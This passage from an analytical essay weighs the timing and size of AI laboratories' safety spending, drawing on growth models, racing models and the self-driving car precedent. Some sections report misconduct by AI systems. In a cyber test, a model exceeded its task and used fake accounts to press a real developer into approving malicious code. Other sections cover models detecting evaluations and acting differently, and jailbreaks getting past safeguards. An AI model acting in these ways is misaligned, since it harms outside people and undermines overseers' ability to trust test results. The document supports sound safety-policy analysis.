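| Most that customers may lose | Customers pay for everything | Research may pay too, and its chips can later serve customers | Research may pay too, but its chips can't serve customers |
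|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

With the smallest sacrifice, timing matters far more than who pays. Switching from a constant share to a front-loaded one lowers the risk by almost 7 percentage points, and letting research contribute as well lowers it by less than 1 further point. With the largest sacrifice, customers alone can't bring the risk below 30 per cent.

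### Spending early or spending more as society grows richer

Older growth models suggest that safety's share should rise over time. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) studies a society that divides its research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As people grow richer, extra purchases matter less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* sums this up by calling safety "a luxury good".

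In the version of consumer preferences that Jones used for the 2025 estimate, an extra year of life is worth ūc² − c to someone who consumes c a year, where ū is a constant. Suppose ū is 5. A person who consumes 1 unit a year values another year of life at 4 units, and a person who consumes 2 units values it at 18. The richer person consumes twice as much but values a year of life four and a half times as much, so they will want to spend a larger share of their income on safety.

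Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model applies similar reasoning to existential risk. In the model, scientists work on either consumption or safety technology. Jones summarizes it as suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face great danger but not yet rich enough to pay for sufficient protection. Faster growth might even be safer, because it would shorten that period.

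Three assumptions lead Gan to the opposite conclusion about timing. The most direct cause is that the regulator gives a unit of customer service the same weight whenever customers receive it. Customers in the model don't value additional service less as they get more of it over the months, so growing wealth does not push spending towards safety.

The end date also matters, because knowledge protects the laboratory only for the time remaining after it is gained, which is almost none by the last month. If the danger had no end date, even late research would protect the laboratory for a long time.

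The third assumption is that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. Researchers learn as much per month from 5 per cent of compute at the start as they do from 5 per cent 18 months later, when the laboratory has eight times as many chips. But customers get more from a given share as compute grows, so they lose more and more to a fixed safety share. After allowing for discounting, this effect alone makes the ratio of safety's compute to customers' compute fall by at least 10 per cent a month, as long as neither has reached a limit. The effect disappears if learning from dedicated compute also grows with the square root of total compute, but the end date is still a reason to spend early.

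The two views can be compatible because they cover different lengths of time. A society could raise its safety share over decades as it grows richer and still do most of its safety research early in an 18-month burst of AI progress.

They conflict more directly over proposals for a safety share that rises with capability, such as ptd's. The AI Futures Project expects stronger AI to help with safety research in the later stages, but Gan's baseline assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as productive during the period and safety research no more productive. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive before safety's share could rise relative to customers', and even then it might not. If AI helps safety researchers anywhere near as much as Gan assumes it helps capability researchers, the case for front-loading is much weaker.

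### Why competing companies spend too little

Gan's regulator cares about catastrophe and can tell the laboratory what to do. A company that decides for itself has less reason to spend on safety, because other people bear much of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, whose victims suffer harm that the developer does not bear.

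Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose three companies would each lose $300 billion in a catastrophe, and one of them could make it 1 percentage point less likely by waiting a month. The delay would cut the three companies' combined expected loss by $9 billion, but the company that waits would gain only $3 billion of that. If it expects to lose $5 billion in business to its rivals by waiting, it will not wait. The rivals would gain that business, so the delay would have left the three companies better off overall.

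*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

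When there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it might as well stay in and hope to win, as Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work.

The same threshold determines whether richer companies are safer. Giving each company more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives if there are few competitors, but raises it if there are many. So a growing industry can't be relied on to produce enough safety work simply because its companies have more money. The economists see some promise in mergers, credible commitments to go slowly, and a cautious public AI project that would encourage private companies to be more careful.

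In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare three racing laboratories with the same three under a common limit on capability research, set to maximise their joint gains. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under the common limit, development takes 69 months and the risk is 4.1 per cent. Requiring every racing laboratory to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety reduces the risk only to 53.6 per cent. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals slow down only partly.

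The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would put half their compute into capability research. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight. The comparison still shows a weakness in safety floors, since a laboratory can meet the floor and have as much to gain from speed as before.

Other models allow for more voluntary restraint. In Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking companies can sometimes pause together while safety research catches up, provided they have not gone too far beyond the safe level. But faster safety research does not rule out a race, even when it advances almost as fast as AI development can. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that companies may also release AI too late, because each wants to learn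 from a rival's mistakes first. They expect premature release to be more likely when the companies' technologies are similar.

If companies underspend on safety because others bear the harm, a government could make them pay for some of it. Jones ends the 2025 paper by asking whether to tax AI chips and use the money for safety research. A 5 per cent tax on $40 billion of chips would raise $2 billion, and the revenue would double if chip purchases doubled. Safety funding would then grow with the industry, and no one would need to decide which of a company's projects count as safety. But the tax would also fall on chips used to serve customers.

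## Whether the self-driving precedent carries over to general-purpose AI

A self-driving car does one job on approved roads, while a general-purpose model takes on almost any task its users give it. Such a difference can weaken the precedent if the methods or pressures that made car companies careful would work less well on an AI laboratory. It can also strengthen the case for safety spending if it makes AI more dangerous or its dangers harder to find. Most of the differences in the table do both.

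| Feature | Driverless cars | General-purpose models | Precedent | Case for safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of use | Approved roads, speeds and weather | Whatever users ask for | Weaker | Stronger |
| Standard to beat | Human crash rate | None agreed | Weaker | Stronger, mainly for better measurement |
| Sale | Only when close to perfect | Possible with known flaws | Much weaker | Stronger where customers do not bear the harm |
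| Harm | Local and traceable | Sometimes diffuse, deliberate or irreversible | Weaker | Stronger |
| Rules | Permits, recalls and company liability | Fewer binding rules | Weaker | Little changed; stronger case for rules |
| Testing | The car does not suspect a test | The model may suspect a test | Weaker | Stronger, for better tests more than for extra trials |

### Failures the two technologies share

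Missy Cummings, an automation specialist and former safety adviser to NHTSA, thinks self-driving cars and chatbots have more in common than people assume. She writes in IEEE Spectrum that both make statistical guesses, the car about the next steering movement and the chatbot about the next word. This makes their failures hard to predict. A car can behave differently on the same road at different times of day, possibly because the sun has moved, and a chatbot can change its answer when a user reorders the words of a question.

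Cummings also argues that when software takes over, human error moves from the driver to the programmer, where it is harder to correct. The software then needs constant upkeep. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus because its model estimated where the rear would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar data that correctly detected it. Language models also go out of date as the world changes. The need for upkeep is a good reason to keep spending on safety after a product works. It doesn't show that safety spending should match capability spending, because the cost of upkeep depends on how quickly conditions change and how widely people use the product.

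The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected to such comparisons in an October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. Patel argued that car developers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide. Putting AI to work in a new field might therefore be like taking a finished self-driving car to another city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy only partly agreed, because language models still make many mistakes and have gaps that developers need to fill.

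Waymo's experience partly supports Patel, because its cars now use a component trained with Google's general model to help interpret unusual scenes. But a system that fails less often can still fail unpredictably, and this part of Cummings's argument matters most for safety budgets.

### Open-ended use and the missing baseline

In *Self-Driving Cars*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered the subject since 2016, said he expects driverless cars will always have a service area, much as mobile phones have coverage maps. A fixed area lets the developer test a car before launch in the conditions it is likely to meet. Cummings wants regulators to define operating boundaries for other AI systems too, and to issue permits based on them. This could work for a model that only sorts a hospital's appointment letters. But the developer of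 a general assistant can't list its tasks in advance, because users invent them after release.

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, suggested a partial solution in which businesses could tidy up their own processes until the model receives only work it can handle reliably. Each business would in effect set its own operating domain. But these limits only restrict people who choose to follow them, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use the general model directly.

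Waymo can also compare its cars with human drivers. Estimates of how often people crash differ by a factor of more than two, but they at least count the same kind of event. A general-purpose model has no single human benchmark. Developers could create one for some uses, for example by comparing security flaws in code written by AI and by professional programmers. Other uses have no human benchmark, since no person answers millions of strangers' questions a day, and a catastrophe that has never happened has no observed rate.

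Lee advises the AI safety movement to "get specific", and the self-driving cases support this. The Uber and Cruise crashes depended on whether the software kept a record of where an object had been and whether a car should move after hitting someone, not on the ethical dilemmas in the 2016 survey that opens his article. Following Lee's advice in AI would mean making claims that a test could prove wrong, such as "our agents use passwords without permission in fewer than one task in a thousand", rather than "our model is aligned".

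However, specific claims only cover hazards that someone has already imagined. In its August 2026 risk report, a structured argument much like a safety case, Anthropic also tries to deal with unknown hazards. One of its claims is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful goals that affect their behaviour across many situations) without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence, and thinks each on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a strong conclusion if they are independent, but a much weaker one if they all depend on how models behave during tests.

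### Products that sell before they are safe

Lee says a self-driving car has to be close to perfect "or you don't have a product at all". A language model can make mistakes and still sell if it has a narrow task or a person checks its work. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported in December 2025 that people could still bypass the safeguards of every system the institute (AISI) had tested. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The companies were improving their safeguards, but they didn't have to make them secure before selling the models.

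Driver assistance is a closer parallel to general-purpose AI than driverless taxis are. In 2024 Lee drove a Tesla in San Francisco for about 45 minutes using its driver-assistance system and had to take over twice, once because the car was about to hit a plastic post. Waymo's driverless taxis didn't make even a minor mistake during his nine rides, which totaled about three hours. Tesla could sell its system anyway because the driver remained responsible. An AI lab that tells users to check its model's answers is in a similar position.

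Semafor argued in October 2025 that many uses of AI will require near perfection too. People accept the occasional mistake from a human assistant, but they would stop using an AI assistant that bought them a ticket to Istanbul instead of Miami. If so, customers will push laboratories to make models more reliable as the models do more on their own. They will push hardest on the mistakes they notice and that cost them money. They have less reason to push against misuse that harms others, such as a criminal using the same model to break into a bank, because the bank and its depositors bear the loss.

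This difference weakens the precedent more than any other, because car companies had a strong commercial reason to make driverless cars safe. It also strengthens the case for safety spending that protects people other than the customer, though governments may have to fund that spending or require it by law.

### Harm that is harder to trace or undo

Investigators may struggle to explain a crash even when they can trace it to a particular car, as they could with Cruise. After Joshua Brown died in a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, an NTSB employee said the data showed that the system had not detected a truck but did not show why. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the car's software as largely off-limits to investigators.

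Harm from a general-purpose model can be hard to notice. If a model adds the same subtle security flaw to thousands of companies' software, people may not connect the resulting break-ins. The harm can also be deliberate, because a user asks for it or because the model chooses a harmful way to complete its task.

AISI encountered the second problem in July 2026 while testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used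 fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Cummings's remark that a language model may give you nonsense, while a car can kill you, understates what models can do once they have internet access.

Irreversible harm is a bigger problem for the precedent. After its 2023 crash, Cruise could recall its cars and change the software. If humans permanently lost control of an AI system, nobody could recall it, so the safety work would have to come first. This supports spending early, regardless of what car companies did. The Roots of Progress, a blog about technology and progress, notes that people once made technology safer mainly by learning from disasters, and later began to demand more care in advance. It contrasts the extensive testing of self-driving cars with the little testing that the first cars received, and treats AI as another example of this demand.

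### Permits, liability and access

Regulators can stop a driverless taxi service by suspending its permits, and the company is liable when its car causes a crash. AI laboratories face fewer binding rules. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. The institute wants to help the industry establish best practice, which could later inform formal standards.

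Outside evaluators also depend on the laboratories' cooperation, whereas California's DMV can suspend a robotaxi company's permit without the company's agreement. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR worked unpaid, which removes one conflict of interest, and disclosed the terms of its agreement with Anthropic. It could send requests to the model and received some information from Anthropic, which could then review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

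An AI laboratory has less reason than a robotaxi company to fear that a regulator will shut down its product, though this contrast is easy to exaggerate given how little Arizona required of Uber. A larger safety budget would not create that regulatory pressure, so the difference mainly supports stronger rules.

### When a model suspects a test

Suppose a developer runs a car through a type of simulated junction 3,000 times without a crash. By the formula that RAND applied to road miles, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate at such junctions is below about 0.1 per cent. This assumes that the car would drive the same way outside the test. The simulation may be unrealistic, but the car doesn't detect that it is being tested and drive more carefully as a result.

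Language models can often tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues found that 24 of 37 openly available models could detect tests better than chance, though the best scored only 0.714.

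UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may consider that it is being tested and still behave as it would in real use. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's own audit linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for the company's Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed the model's behaviour.

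Every trial counts if the model's awareness of being tested makes no difference to its behavior. But if awareness makes it behave well, only the trials in which it suspects nothing show what it would do when it thinks the situation is real. The figures in the table are for this worst case, with 3,000 trials and no failures.

| Share of trials in which the model suspects a test | Trials that still count | Upper limit on the failure rate when it suspects nothing (95% confidence) |
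|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 43% | 1,710 | 0.2% |
| 96% | 120 | 2.5% |
| 100% | 0 | No useful limit |

At 96 per cent, the developer would need 75,000 trials to get back to a limit of 0.1 per cent. Even that may not be enough, because the few scenarios that raise no suspicion might also be the easiest. At 100 per cent, further trials of the same kind add nothing. The developer would do better to spend the money on more realistic tests, or on interpretability research that doesn't rely only on the model's behaviour.

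Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in use, because it may take fewer precautions when a situation doesn't appear to be real. Nayan and colleagues describe good behaviour in tests as an optimistic upper bound on behaviour in use, but they also found that presenting requests as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points.

Mythos 5 may have behaved badly in the July incident partly for this reason. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

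Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. A developer could run matched scenarios that differ only in how artificial they look and compare the failure rates, since repeating the same test will not settle the disagreement.

### Karpathy's "march of nines"

Karpathy describes the development of self-driving cars as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99 per cent of the time has two. In his words, "Every single nine is the same amount of work."

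The table applies this to a company that wants no more than about 100 failures a day as use of its AI system grows. It assumes that each nine costs $50 million. The last column shows how many trials must run without a failure before the company can be 95 per cent confident that its system is reliable enough.

| Tasks a day | Reliability needed | Total cost of reaching it | Trials needed to prove it |
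|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | $50 million | About 30 |
| 10,000 | 99% | $100 million | About 300 |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | $150 million | About 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | $200 million | About 30,000 |

Use grows a thousandfold, while the cost of making the system reliable grows only fourfold. If capability spending grew anywhere near as fast as use, safety's share of spending would fall. The number of trials grows in proportion to use, but each trial may cost very little if it is automated. Karpathy's rule is therefore a reason to keep spending on reliability, but not to keep safety's share constant.

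Karpathy's account of the nines is only a rule of thumb. He was not sure whether Tesla had gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there. If the company's staff and computing power grew during that time, each nine could have cost more than the last even if it took equally long.

Karpathy thinks production software needs similar care, because a mistake could expose the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He makes an exception for casual programming, where failures matter less. Patel replied that running another copy of a model costs a company far less than another car, so AI should spread faster. Karpathy agreed and said software was vastly easier to change than anything physical. A developer can correct a flaw in every copy at once, but if the software spreads quickly, a flaw can do more damage before anyone finds it.

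Patel also noted that human drivers make a mistake about once every seven years. A coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would fail much more often, because it works continuously.

### The cost of waiting for a safer technology

In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that too much caution also kills people. In 2017, Congress considered two bills that would have created national rules for self-driving cars, but passed neither. More than 278,000 people died on US roads between 2018 and 2024. Frazier and Thierer don't blame the bills' opponents for all of these deaths, but they think earlier adoption would have saved many lives. They call deaths from such delays an "invisible graveyard". To avoid similar delays with AI, they want Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models.

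The argument is sound for a technology that is ready and known to be safer, but the cars were probably not ready in 2018. Lee recalls that Waymo ordered tens of thousands of vehicles that year because it believed it was close to launching a national service. Its first service used safety drivers for about two years because unusual situations were harder to handle than the company had expected. Labenz also said government oversight had been much less restrictive than many people feared.

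The number of lives at stake was also smaller than the road death total suggests. At the 2013 US death rate, to prevent 1 per cent of the 278,000 deaths, driverless cars would have had to replace about 255 billion miles of human driving without killing anyone. That is more than 900 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

Koopman thinks it will take years to learn whether robotaxis make roads safer overall. He considers Waymo's claims overstated and says they would not apply to other companies even if they were true. Rigorous rules would help the industry earn public trust and realise the technology's safety benefits, according to an article in Scientific American. Cruise's history fits this view, since one badly handled crash took its cars off the road.

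R Street's argument works best for particular uses of general-purpose AI. If a medical model made fewer serious mistakes than doctors in a good trial, delaying it would lead to avoidable deaths. But nobody can run an equivalent trial for every use of a general-purpose model. Safety spending also doesn't have to cause delay, because money for faster validation could bring a useful product to market sooner. The argument is stronger against rules that slow capability research, because those rules would delay beneficial uses along with dangerous ones.

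### What could transfer

AI laboratories could adopt the principle of evidence before exposure, but they would have to apply it earlier than self-driving car companies do. A self-driving car endangers the public only once it leaves the test track. UK AISI says AI risks now emerge during development, and the July incident happened during a test. A laboratory would therefore need evidence before it connected a model to the internet or let staff use it widely, as well as before release.

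Independent checks are also worth copying, although outsiders would need more access than they do with cars. For general-purpose models, researchers have no equivalent of Waymo's crash reports, so they need the laboratory's logs and the right to choose their own tests.

Waymo expands in stages by adding new cities and types of road. An AI laboratory could instead expand what an agent may do, letting it first read a customer's email, then draft replies for approval, and finally send them without approval. Each stage would produce evidence from real use, which would reduce the problem of test awareness but not eliminate it, because a model could behave well until it had wider permissions. RAND's researchers, in a summary quoted by Schneier, wanted rules for self-driving cars to evolve with the technology. AI rules could likewise change as each stage revealed new problems.

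A spending ratio is much harder to transfer. Even if Waymo published a reliable figure, it would reflect the cost of sensors, simulated roads and city-by-city testing. An AI laboratory that adopted staged release and independent checks could work out its safety budget from the tests each stage required. This budget would probably rise as its models gained new permissions, but the self-driving record contains no evidence that it would rise at the same rate as capability spending.
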